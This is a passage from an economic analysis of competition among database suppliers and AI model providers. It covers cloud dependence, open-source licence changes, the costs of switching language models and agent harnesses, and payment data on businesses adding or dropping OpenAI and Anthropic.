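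Snowflake depends heavily on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which host its service and sell competing analytical databases. In 2023 it promised to spend at least $2.5 billion with Amazon over five years. In the year to January 2025, it spent roughly 30 cents of every dollar of product revenue on delivering its service, and much of that spending went to cloud companies.

Amazon has had reason to tolerate Snowflake. When a customer chooses Snowflake on Amazon's cloud over Redshift, Amazon loses a database sale but still rents out the computers. If Amazon hindered Snowflake, the customer could use Snowflake on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon would lose both. This protection works only because Snowflake runs on several clouds and customers ask for it by name. It also does not guarantee profits. Snowflake lost about $1.3 billion that year on revenue of about $3.6 billion.

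### When cloud companies offered the same software

MongoDB, Elastic and Redis had a harder problem than Snowflake because they had published their code. MongoDB stores records as flexible documents instead of rows in fixed tables. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, which searches large volumes of text and computer logs. Redis keeps data in a computer's memory, where programs can read it quickly. All three products became popular with developers partly because they were free, and the companies then had to find customers willing to pay.

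All three eventually changed their licences to stop cloud companies from selling their software as a service without paying. Each adopted a version of the Server Side Public License, which requires a company that offers the software as a service to publish the code of everything it uses to run that service, including its management, monitoring and backup tools. No large cloud company would agree to that, so in practice these companies must buy a licence or stop using new versions.

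MongoDB changed its licence in October 2018, complaining mainly about cloud companies in Asia that hosted its software. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database that accepts requests written for MongoDB but does not use MongoDB's new code. Amazon could therefore offer a similar product without copying anything the new licence covered.

Elastic also changed its licence in January 2021, more than five years after Amazon had begun to host Elasticsearch. Amazon forked the last version under the old licence as OpenSearch. Redis changed its licence in March 2024, and within days Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. The new licences could not revoke existing rights to older code, so both forks began with years of the original companies' work.

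None of the three companies collapsed. MongoDB's revenue rose from about $267 million in the year it changed its licence to $2.0 billion six years later. It now earns most of its revenue from Atlas, its own hosted service, which runs on the three large clouds. Redis remained much more popular than Valkey throughout 2025, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World’s Most Popular Databases*.

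It is hard to know how much the licences helped, because MongoDB had launched Atlas two years before it changed its licence, and demand for hosted databases was growing quickly. Elastic offered a standard open-source licence again in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025, which suggests that they had lost some support among developers because of the restrictions. The forks gave customers a way to stay on free software, so the companies had less room to raise prices than Oracle once did.

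### Snowflake and Databricks move into Oracle's territory

Databricks, founded in 2013, also came out of Berkeley. Its founders had created Spark, a free system that processes large amounts of data on many computers at once, and customers used it to prepare data for machine learning. Microsoft competes with Databricks but has also sold its product as Azure Databricks since 2018. Openbase's *Cloud Database Management Systems*, a summary of Gartner's 2025 assessment, places Databricks and Snowflake among the leaders alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

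Databricks and Snowflake both grew by helping customers analyse data that other systems had collected. In 2025 each bought a PostgreSQL company and began to offer databases for the everyday records that applications read and change, which is Oracle's oldest business. Databricks agreed in May to buy Neon for about $1 billion, and Snowflake announced in June that it was buying Crunchy Data for a reported $250 million.

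Databricks bought Neon chiefly to serve new applications rather than to take over old payroll systems. It said that AI agents were creating more than 80% of Neon's new databases. An agent that builds and tests a small application may need a database for only a moment, and Neon can create one in under a second. Foley's *AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, and Google Cloud Lead the Database Market* cites Databricks data in which about half of such applications use the database's computing power for less than ten seconds. Databricks sells to this market and may exaggerate its importance, since databases used so briefly could be numerous and still bring in little money.

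### Who receives the money now?

Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, in that order, had the largest database revenues in 2025, according to Gartner's annual ranking. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) reports that Oracle led for eight years and fell to third in 2019. Amazon rose from seventh in 2013 to first by 2022, and Google reached fourth by 2021. Foley, who has worked for Oracle, IBM and MongoDB, notes that the top nine have not changed places for three years.

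Gartner's public chart ranks companies without giving their market shares, but company accounts allow a rough estimate for some independents. Gartner puts the whole market at $119.7 billion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Named a Cloud Database Leader* (2026), an advertisement for a report published in late 2025. The figure is probably for 2024. Based on revenue in the nearest financial years, Snowflake would have about 3.0% of the market, MongoDB 1.7% and Teradata 1.5%.

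These shares are approximate, because analysts disagree widely about what counts as a database. *The Coolest Database System Companies Of The 2026 Big Data 100* (Whiting, 2026) cites an estimate of $186.1 billion for the market in 2025, which would bring Snowflake's share closer to 2%. Gartner's figures imply that customers spend about $77 billion on cloud databases, while Dev Newsletter's *State of Databases 2026* gives $22.4 billion. On any of the larger estimates, though, even the most successful independents of the past 20 years hold a much smaller share of the market than Oracle did in 2008.

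The ranking also mixes companies that make databases with companies that host them. Amazon develops some databases, but it also earns money when a customer runs MySQL, PostgreSQL or Oracle in its data centres. A free database can therefore have many users while most of the revenue goes to a cloud company. Open-source suppliers had about 0.84% of database revenue in 2008. Customers later paid for hosted open-source databases, but much of that money went to companies that had not written the software.

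### Did newcomers replace old databases or win new workloads?

The table covers 17 companies, including some that failed. Several others mattered too, so it is a selection of cases and not a census.

| Company | Founded | What was new | Dependence on a larger company | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1977 | First relational database on sale | Used IBM's published ideas | Independent |
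| Teradata | 1979 | Analysis on many processors at once | Part of NCR, 1991–2007 | Independent again |
| Ingres | 1980 | Commercial version of Berkeley's database | Little before its sale | Bought in 1990 |
| Informix | 1980 | Databases for small Unix computers | Little | Bought by IBM, 2001 |
| Sybase | 1984 | Databases for office networks | Licensed its code to Microsoft | Bought by SAP, 2010 |
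| MySQL AB | 1995 | Free database suited to websites | Oracle owned its main storage engine | Bought by Sun, 2008 |
| EnterpriseDB | 2004 | PostgreSQL that can run Oracle applications | Little | Owned by investment firms |
| MongoDB | 2007 | Flexible documents instead of tables | Rents from three cloud companies | Independent |
| Monty Program (later MariaDB) | 2009 | MySQL outside Oracle's control | Used code from Oracle's MySQL | Bought by an investment firm, 2024 |
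| RethinkDB | 2009 | Sent changes to applications at once | Little | Closed, 2016 |
| Redis | 2011 | Very fast storage in memory | Cloud companies hosted its code | Independent |
| Elastic | 2012 | Search of text and logs | Cloud companies hosted its code | Independent |
| Snowflake | 2012 | Separate storage and processing | Rents from three cloud companies | Independent |
| Crunchy Data | 2012 | Support and hosting for PostgreSQL | Rented cloud computers | Bought by Snowflake, 2025 |
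| Fauna | About 2012 | Database spread over several regions | Rented cloud computers | Closed, 2025 |
| Databricks | 2013 | Large-scale processing for machine learning | Rents from cloud companies; Microsoft resells it | Independent |
| Neon | 2021 | PostgreSQL databases created in moments | Rented cloud computers | Bought by Databricks, 2025 |

Most of the successful companies began with work that older databases did badly or not at all. MySQL grew with the web, Elastic with log search, and Databricks with machine learning. This supports the hypothesis that newcomers win new workloads more often than they replace established suppliers in old ones.

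The best evidence comes from the European Commission's figures for 2007, which divide database sales by type of computer. IBM still led on mainframes, 28 years after Oracle's first sale. Oracle had 49.7% of sales on Unix and 66.5% on Linux and other open-source systems. On Windows it had 26.2% and came second to Microsoft. Each of the three companies was strongest on a type of computer where it had arrived early, and none had driven another out of its strongest market.

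Direct evidence on customers supports the same conclusion. The Commission found that customers rarely moved existing databases and usually bought extra capacity from the supplier they already had. In Kretschmer's British data, described earlier, far more workplaces added a second database than abandoned their first.

A supplier can lose most of its market share without losing any customers, so Oracle's fall from first to third is not necessarily evidence against the hypothesis. IDC's estimates imply that Oracle had database revenue of about $8.9 billion in 2008. If it had earned the same amount in a market of $119.7 billion, its share would have dropped from 43.5% to about 7%. The two market totals are not fully comparable, since IDC's counts only relational databases. But a market that has grown nearly sixfold leaves plenty of room for newcomers to grow without taking customers from other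 suppliers.

Snowflake is a partial exception because it won new work but also replaced older analytics systems, including some of Teradata's. Teradata's shrinking revenue is consistent with this. Analytics systems are easier to replace than a bank's main database. They usually hold copies of records kept elsewhere, so a customer can run the old and new systems side by side and compare their reports, and a failed report does not stop the customer from taking orders.

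EnterpriseDB tried the opposite strategy, seeking to attract Oracle's existing customers with a database that could run many of their applications unchanged. Four years after its founding, it had revenue of $12.5 million, while Oracle earned billions. EnterpriseDB survived, and Gartner still includes it among notable suppliers, but it never threatened Oracle as much as Microsoft or Amazon did.

### How much can the survivors prove?

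Nine of the 17 companies in the table were outside the control of a larger technology company at the end of 2025, but this doesn't mean a new database company has an even chance of surviving independently. Histories of an industry tend to make success look more common than it was, because people remember the companies that succeeded (survivorship bias). DB-Engines listed 437 databases in 2026, and few buyers could name more than 20.

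The bias also affects the hypothesis about new workloads. Suppose that 90 start-ups aim at new workloads, ten try to replace old databases, and one in ten of each group survives. Nine survivors will have aimed at new workloads and only one will have replaced an old database, even though both strategies worked equally well. A proper test would need a list of every start-up and its original aim, and no such list seems to exist. The figures for mainframes, Unix and Windows are more convincing because they cover sales by all suppliers, not just the successful ones.

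Recent survivors may not last, either. Informix was independent for 21 years and Sybase for 26. At the end of 2025, Snowflake was 13 years old and Databricks was 12, ages at which Sybase was still one of the best-known names in the industry.

Some companies had new ideas but could not earn enough from them to survive. Fauna, whose database spread an application's records over several regions and did not require customers to run their own servers, shut down in May 2025. RethinkDB appealed to developers whose applications, such as shared documents and games, needed live updates. After it closed, its co-founder Slava Akhmechet wrote that thousands of people had used the product, often at work, but that most had been unwilling to pay anything for it.

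## What makes it costly to change from one AI model to another?

A customer can sometimes send a request to a different language model by changing only the access key and the model's name. The rest of the request consists of the customer's instructions (the prompt), the text to work on and a few settings. Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI popularised, and aggregators such as OpenRouter handle most of the remaining differences. Demirer and colleagues point out that without an aggregator, a customer has to connect to each API separately and track its prices, speed and outages.

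Some settings still don't carry over. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several models in *PromptBridge* but could not set the "temperature", which controls how much answers vary, on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Meta's Llama 3 has a special label for tool use that OpenAI's GPT models lack. An engineer can usually handle such differences in a few days. Most of the cost of changing models comes from what the customer has built around the old one.

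### Prompts and tests

A prompt for a business application may contain dozens of rules about what to answer, what to refuse and how to format the result. Engineers adjust the wording until one model follows the rules reliably, but another model may follow them less reliably with the same wording.

*PromptBridge* used programming problems to test how well prompts written for GPT-4o worked on other models, both unchanged and after its own tool had adapted them. On one set of competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5%. The newer o3 solved 49% with GPT-4o's prompt and 56% with an adapted one, so a customer that upgraded without changing its prompts would have got most of the benefit.

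Moving to a weaker model was riskier. GPT-4o solved 91% of a set of simpler problems, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 69% with the same prompt. Adapting the prompt raised that to 80%, so about half of the drop came from the prompt rather than the model. These models are now old, and most of the researchers worked at Accenture, a consultancy that can sell help with such moves.

Adapting prompts made less difference in a larger test at Amazon. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract details such as colour and screen size from a dataset of 128,000 product records. With the old prompt, the models scored between 75% and 78% on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses details or gets them wrong. Automatically adapting the text prompts added 0.5 to 1.5 points. Task descriptions carried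 over well between models, but instructions about output format often needed changes.

The adapted prompts could also be expensive to use. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adaptation raised the score by 0.6 points but increased the cost per request from 5 cents to 16 cents. A company making a million requests a month would pay about $111,000 more each month for that small improvement, so it might do better to keep the old prompt.

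Other studies took prompts tuned closely to one model and tried them on others. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a model's own tuned prompt improved its results by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt improved them by 1.3. On a test of logical inference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), other models' prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), another model's prompt improved results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. An old prompt will therefore often work on a new model, but the customer has to test it to find out.

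*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint tested 11 possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku, the model its question-answering service ran on. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for customer-service staff. Two open-weight models from OpenAI failed because they could not consistently produce the XML format the product required. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

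The old prompt otherwise worked surprisingly well with the replacement models. The team rewrote it for one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better overall.

Judging the answers was harder, because automatic graders make mistakes. Three people marked 146 answers by hand to estimate how often each grader was wrong. Even the best automatic grader accepted more than a third of the wrong answers to Verint's own test questions. But a company only has to do this marking once for each set of questions. It can reuse the questions and the marks, so later changes of model should cost less.

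Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, ties the customer more tightly to the supplier. A customer that switches can reuse the examples but must pay to train the new model, and it can't take a fine-tuned closed model with it. In their survey of executives for a16z, Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved from fine-tuning to writing better prompts and using different models for different tasks. Start-ups still often fine-tune open-weight models, which they can move from one host to another.

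### Agents and their memory

Small differences between models matter more for an agent because it takes many steps to complete a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82% of its tasks. If it switches to a model that gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete 54%.

An agent also depends on the software around the model, called a harness, which runs the model's commands, sends back the results and decides when a task is complete. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tuning the same harness separately for GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 difficult computing tasks. GPT-6-sol's success rate rose from 50.3% to 55.5%, and DeepSeek's from 56.8% to 64.0%.

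DeepSeek's harness required more evidence that a task was complete, while GPT-6-sol's handled interrupted sessions and showed the model what had changed in its files. Each model did worse with the other's harness than with its own.

Time limits can be specific to a model too. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) fitted its time limits to GPT-5.4 at the "high" reasoning setting. When set to reason for longer, the model ran out of time and failed more often.

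But a harness tuned for one model can also help another. *HarnessNet* (2026) tuned a harness for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks and then replaced the model. Without any harness, Gemma4 and Ornith1.5-9B both failed most of the tasks. With this one, Gemma4 completed 69% and Ornith1.5-9B completed 50%.

Agents also need tool definitions, which describe the functions they may use, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The customer's functions stay the same after a switch, but engineers may have to rewrite the descriptions and must check that the new model picks the right function and fills in the right details.

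A long-running agent keeps a record of its past work, which can affect how well a new model performs. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model start a series of linked tasks, such as planning a trip, and another finish it. Strong models generally did worse after taking over from a weak one than when they had done all the work themselves. This held even when the weak model had got the same earlier tasks right and wrong as the strong one.

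When a strong model took over an agent's work from a weaker one, it tended to copy the weaker model's habits, such as checking its work less often. Replacing the weaker model's records with summaries reduced the copying and raised one strong model's average score from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its score when it worked alone from the start. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore gain less than it expects from the better model unless it also edits the agent's history.

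The format of an agent's stored memory also affects how hard it is to change models. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, on 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Facts stored in a fixed format, such as "Project A, deadline, Friday", survived a change of model almost perfectly. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when the models changed in one direction and fell by 13 in the other.

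This is probably because Qwen wrote better notes than Llama. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the necessary evidence, while Llama's kept only 65%. So a new model could do better with good notes from its predecessor than with poor notes of its own.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping the original records. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes without the originals, they never got back to 90% of the new model's normal accuracy. With the originals, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

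The difficulty of switching also depends on who stores the accumulated memory. Watson (2026), in *The Last AI Switching Cost?*, calls this memory one of the last real switching costs in business software. OpenAI and Google hold some of it on their own servers, while Anthropic's memory tool stores files on the customer's servers. No developer offers a standard way to export memory to a competitor. Watson's employer, the investment firm Activant, favours companies that keep memory in the customer's database, so the firm has reason to exaggerate the problem.

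Losing cached context is a much smaller obstacle. Anthropic and Google charge about 90% less for a prompt they have already stored, but another model can't use that cache. At $3 per million tokens, under the terms Watson reports for Anthropic, storing a 100,000-token prompt for five minutes costs 37.5 cents. Paying this again after a single move is trivial, and it adds up only for agents that change models every few steps.

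### Approval, habits and contracts

Many models failed Verint's internal vetting before anyone tested their answers. Reviewers checked them for bias, privacy risks, licence terms, cost and availability in every region where customers needed the service. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers of the finalists, but it cost more and was not available everywhere.

Such reviews favour suppliers that a company already uses. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred AI products from their established software suppliers when available, partly because the products were simpler to buy and worked with existing systems.

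An agent needs a closer review than a chatbot because it can change records or spend money. Companies often give a new model the same files and expect the agent to behave as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) calls this an untested assumption and proposes checking whether the agent still follows its rules as consistently as it did with the old model.

For chat subscriptions, the main cost of switching is probably staff time. Employees learn what a particular assistant does well, save instructions that suit it and build up a history of useful conversations. A new assistant may be just as good but still slow them down for a few weeks.

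Contracts can make it more expensive to change models. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million with a cloud company this year and has $200,000 left to spend. If it moves to a model that the cloud company doesn't sell, it may have to pay for the new model and still owe the $200,000. If the cloud company does sell the new model, its cost may count towards the commitment. This gives cloud companies some influence over which models their customers choose.

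The table is a rough guide to where each cost falls, based on what the products contain and not on measured spending.

| Cost | Simple API call | Chat subscription | Multi-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | One or a few prompts | Employees' saved instructions | Many prompts, tool definitions and a harness |
| Testing | Single answers | Often informal | Whole tasks, repeated many times |
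| Stored memory | Usually none | Past conversations and files | Often extensive |
| Security approval | Checks on data and output | Checks on what staff may upload | Also checks on what the agent may do |
| Staff habits | Few people affected | Probably the main cost | Engineers and supervisors |
| Contracts | Unused cloud commitments | Until the subscription ends | Potentially large, because agents use many tokens |

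### When the old model disappears

Companies can put off these costs by continuing to use a model that works. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers still used older models, often because these "work well enough". Only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or 5.2 Pro in production, while 75% of Anthropic's customers used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. They conclude that switching costs are rising and that this benefits suppliers that won customers early.

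The evidence for that conclusion is weak. GPT-5.2 had been on sale for less than two months when a16z published the survey, so many customers may not have had time to switch. Others may have been satisfied with the model they had. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, also benefits if people believe that early customers will stay. Some of the executives' answers suggest the opposite, since they said that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had reduced the need for prompt engineering.

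Customers can't keep a closed model forever, because suppliers retire old ones. Casey and colleagues report that these retirements force Verint to migrate roughly every 12 months, and that each one affects every product built on the model. Verint has more than a dozen such products. Even if it stayed with the same supplier, it would have to test the next model and perhaps change its prompts.

The cost of changing models is a poor measure of lock-in to a supplier, because the supplier is protected only by the extra cost of moving to a rival's model instead of to its own next one. If that difference is small, customers have a good opportunity to leave when the supplier retires a model. Federal offices with IBM's old 1400 series computers were in the same position.

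When Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement, Verint replaced it with Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite where customers needed to process files. Both gave more correct answers than the old model, and Qwen was also cheaper. Because Qwen is an open-weight model, Verint could keep running it even if cloud companies dropped it, although Verint would then have to pay for its own computing.

### How long a move takes to pay for itself

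If moving to a rival's model costs a company $300,000 and saves it $20,000 a month, the move takes 15 months to pay for itself. That is a long time in this market, since Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months. The new model can keep saving the company money after it loses the lead, but if the old supplier matched its price after six months, the company would have saved only $120,000 and would have been $180,000 better off staying.

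Switching models could plausibly cost a company with five applications $300,000. Venkataraman and colleagues estimate that adapting a prompt by hand takes about 60 person-days per model, which at $1,000 a day is $60,000 for each application. Their estimate is probably rough, since they give 60 days for all five models they list.

The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions. In the cases with AI agents, the agents cut the original $200,000 cost of rewriting and testing by 90%. They don't reduce the other $100,000 of the original cost, which pays for approval, training and rollout.

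| Situation | Cost of moving | Monthly gain | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is only cheaper | $300,000 | $20,000 | 15 months |
| It also does $40,000 more valuable work a month | $300,000 | $60,000 | 5 months |
| AI agents do most of the technical work | $120,000 | $20,000 | 6 months |
| Agents do the work and the model is more valuable | $120,000 | $60,000 | 2 months |
| The old model is retiring, and its successor would cost $200,000 to adopt | $100,000 extra | $20,000 | 5 months |

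If a new model resolves more customer complaints or writes code with fewer errors, that benefit may be much larger than the saving on tokens. It is also harder to measure, so a cautious finance department may count only the $20,000 and reject a switch that would have paid off in five months.

Contracts can lengthen the wait. If the company in the first row also had to forfeit $100,000 of prepaid cloud services, its wait would be 20 months.

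There is some evidence that agents could sharply reduce the technical work of switching models. In the Amazon study, automation reduced the human effort from 60 days to two, and the resulting prompts scored about as well as expert-written ones. The whole process took one to six days, not including outside governance review or rollout.

Automated optimisation can also make a prompt much worse. In the *PromptBridge* tests, a widely used optimiser called GEPA produced a prompt that cut Llama's score on the simpler programming problems from 69% to 36%. A company with good tests would notice the drop at once and keep the old prompt, but without such tests it might first hear of the problem from customers.

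## Do companies change AI suppliers in practice?

A law firm that pays OpenAI could cancel its account and pay Anthropic instead, in which case OpenAI loses a customer. The firm could also keep OpenAI and add Anthropic, and OpenAI may lose nothing at first. If the firm already pays both, it could move its contract reviews from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI can then lose most of the firm's spending and still count it as a customer.

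Surveys often combine adding a supplier with replacing one. VentureBeat found that 63% of companies planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement platform for AI computing within a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them intended to leave a supplier, which could be most of them or hardly any.

### What payment records show

Ramp's payment records are the best public evidence on cancellations. *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's analysis of January 2026, reports monthly churn of about 4% for both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, about 61% of customers would still be paying after a year (0.96^12). The true figure could be higher or lower, because new customers often cancel sooner than established ones.

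The equal churn rates don't quite support Ramp's conclusion that businesses were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. OpenAI had about twice as many customers, so the same rate meant about twice as many departures. Its monthly losses were about 1.5% of all businesses on Ramp, while Anthropic's new customers were about 3.5%, so former OpenAI customers could have made up as much as 42% of Anthropic's new ones.

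Ramp's data on the overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers is better evidence. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) later reported that 52% of the businesses using either supplier used both. The table combines these figures with the share of businesses that paid each supplier. The April overlaps are calculated from Ramp's figures, and Kharazian's October numbers give only minimums.

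| 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid both | Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI | OpenAI's customers who also paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% | 79% | About 44% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | About 23% | About 66% | About 71% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | At least 28.6% | At least 64% | At least 70% |

In January fewer than half of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic, its main competitor, but by April about seven in ten did, so adding a supplier was common. Most of OpenAI's remaining customers could now move work to Anthropic without signing up a new supplier.

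Some businesses did replace OpenAI. Between January and April, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic but not OpenAI rose by about 8 percentage points, while the share that paid at least one of them rose by only about 4.5. Unless many OpenAI customers ended up paying neither company, the difference is businesses that dropped OpenAI and kept or adopted Anthropic. They would be about 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp, or a tenth of those that paid OpenAI in January.

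Ramp also reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. "Switched" probably includes businesses that moved their main work but kept the old account. Only about 34% of Anthropic's customers were not paying OpenAI at the time, so if the figures cover the same businesses, at least a fifth of those that switched were still paying OpenAI. Some of the others may have come from Google or another supplier.

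It is unclear whether so many businesses will keep paying two suppliers. Ramp suggested in February that engineers might prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case the overlap would last. Or businesses might be trying out Anthropic before choosing one supplier, and the overlap would then shrink. So far the overlap has grown, from 8% of businesses in early 2025 to at least 28.6% in October 2026. That favours the first explanation, though a long trial period could produce the same growth.

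Ramp's May article calls this a "low-loyalty era" and attributes it partly to low lock-in. It describes customers turning against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy positions, product updates and changes in billing. It makes an exception for Google and Microsoft, which include AI in office software that customers already find hard to leave. Ramp probably undercounts Google's customers because of this bundling.

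These figures are also a poor guide to changes in revenue. Since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue, a few large customers moving most of their work elsewhere could reduce revenue more than thousands of cancellations would, but they would not count as churn.

### One main model, or several?

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues surveyed business leaders in May 2025 for *Contested Ground* (2025) and received 323 usable responses. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80% said their organisation used more than one, and 38% said it used four or more. Using more than one model was most common in technology, at 91%, and least common in manufacturing, at 69%. Fewer companies, 47%, used more than one cloud provider.

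The survey's response rate was only 0.5%, which implies that roughly 65,000 people were invited. They were on the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital business, and those who replied were probably more interested in AI than most managers. Evidence that customers use many suppliers helps companies under investigation for limiting competition, and three of the four researchers had advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

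Asoni and colleagues suggest that companies are protecting themselves against lock-in. That may be true, but a company could also end up with four models because its employees wanted to try them all.

Demirer and colleagues studied records of businesses' use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of these multi-model businesses gave a single model over 90% of their use, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most were experimenting with the other models, not relying on them for particular tasks.

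However, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. A company that used a large OpenAI model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions would count as using two models, though it had only one supplier. A company partway through an upgrade from one OpenAI model to the next would also count. But a company that used OpenAI on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would count as using one model, because the researchers could see only Azure. The study therefore measures how companies divide work among models much better than how they divide it among suppliers.

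The survey and the Azure records could both be accurate for the same company. Suppose a company runs its customer service on an OpenAI model through Azure, and 20 of its 1,000 employees have subscriptions to Claude. A manager answering the survey would report two models, while Azure's records would show one. If the company used Ramp, Ramp's data would show payments to two suppliers.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that popular applications on OpenRouter used models from several developers at once. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. But users of these tools can choose their own model, so a tool could show an even mix of models while each user relied on only one.

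Companies' use of agent-building tools also indicates how much work they give a second supplier. Marshall reports that in an August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools for building agents (69%) called them their main platform. Only 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's equivalent (38%) said the same. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many companies have Anthropic's agent tools and do most of their building elsewhere.

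### Moving work to other models

Customers can also move work to a cheaper model from the same developer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) describes businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August 2026 to 45%. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. Ramp found that the growth in use came mainly from these two developers' mid-priced models, not from open-weight ones.

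A developer can therefore lose revenue to its own cheaper models even if no customer leaves. Customers with high switching costs can still save money by moving to a cheaper model from the same developer, which requires no new contract and often little new vetting.

New models can also take work from the same developer's older ones, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on OpenRouter. Fradkin found no matching fall in use of any other leading model after Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the new model seems to have attracted new work. But Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off as use of Google's more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. Such comparisons can't establish the cause, because a large application might join OpenRouter in the same week as a release.

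Competitors can gain substantial use while use of the leading developers' models also grows. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates weekly use on OpenRouter as follows. The last two columns cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four US developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
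| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion tokens | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four developers' share fell by almost two thirds, but use of their closed models nearly tripled. Use of all other models grew about 16-fold. Some customers must have moved existing work, but new work alone could explain the fall in share.

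Menlo Ventures' estimates of API spending have the same limitation. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in one year, while total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold. If API spending grew equally fast, Google's API revenue would have more than doubled. Its customers may have stayed and sent most of their new work to Anthropic.

### The puzzle of the cheap models

The published version of the study by Demirer and colleagues finds that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of comparable quality. Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of token use on OpenRouter in December 2025, down from 45% that August. If customers could move easily and cared mainly about price, they should have moved to open-weight models long ago.

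Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate what customers gave up by not using open models. In the summer of 2025, for example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than the Chinese open-weight model Qwen 235B, even though Qwen was better on two tests and cheaper. Qwen scored 0.75 on a test of graduate-level science, against 0.67 for GPT-4.1, did better on a coding test, and cost $0.18 per million tokens, against $2.00.

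Nagle and Yue made their estimate in three steps:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models on OpenRouter with an open-weight alternative that was both cheaper and better on a standard test.
2. They calculated what customers would have paid if all the work on those closed models had moved to the alternative. Spending would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and the choice of alternative, with a middle estimate of 70.6%.
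3. They applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model APIs in 2025, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

The second step is more convincing than the third. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical. The $35.1 billion is also extrapolated from a Menlo Ventures estimate for the first half of 2025. Menlo Ventures later put all business spending on using AI in 2025 at $33 billion. Of this, $19 billion went to applications, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). If API spending was at most the remaining $14 billion, the saving would be no more than about $10 billion. The categories may not match exactly, because application makers also buy model APIs.

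Even the $10 billion figure rests on the assumptions that closed models' prices would have stayed the same and that open-weight models need no more tokens to do the same work. Nagle and Yue also note that customers could have made some of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models, so part of what needs explaining is why they were still using old ones.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers who used open-weight models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed. They also found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and test scores. They offer many possible reasons but can't tell which matter most.

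### Do switching costs explain it?

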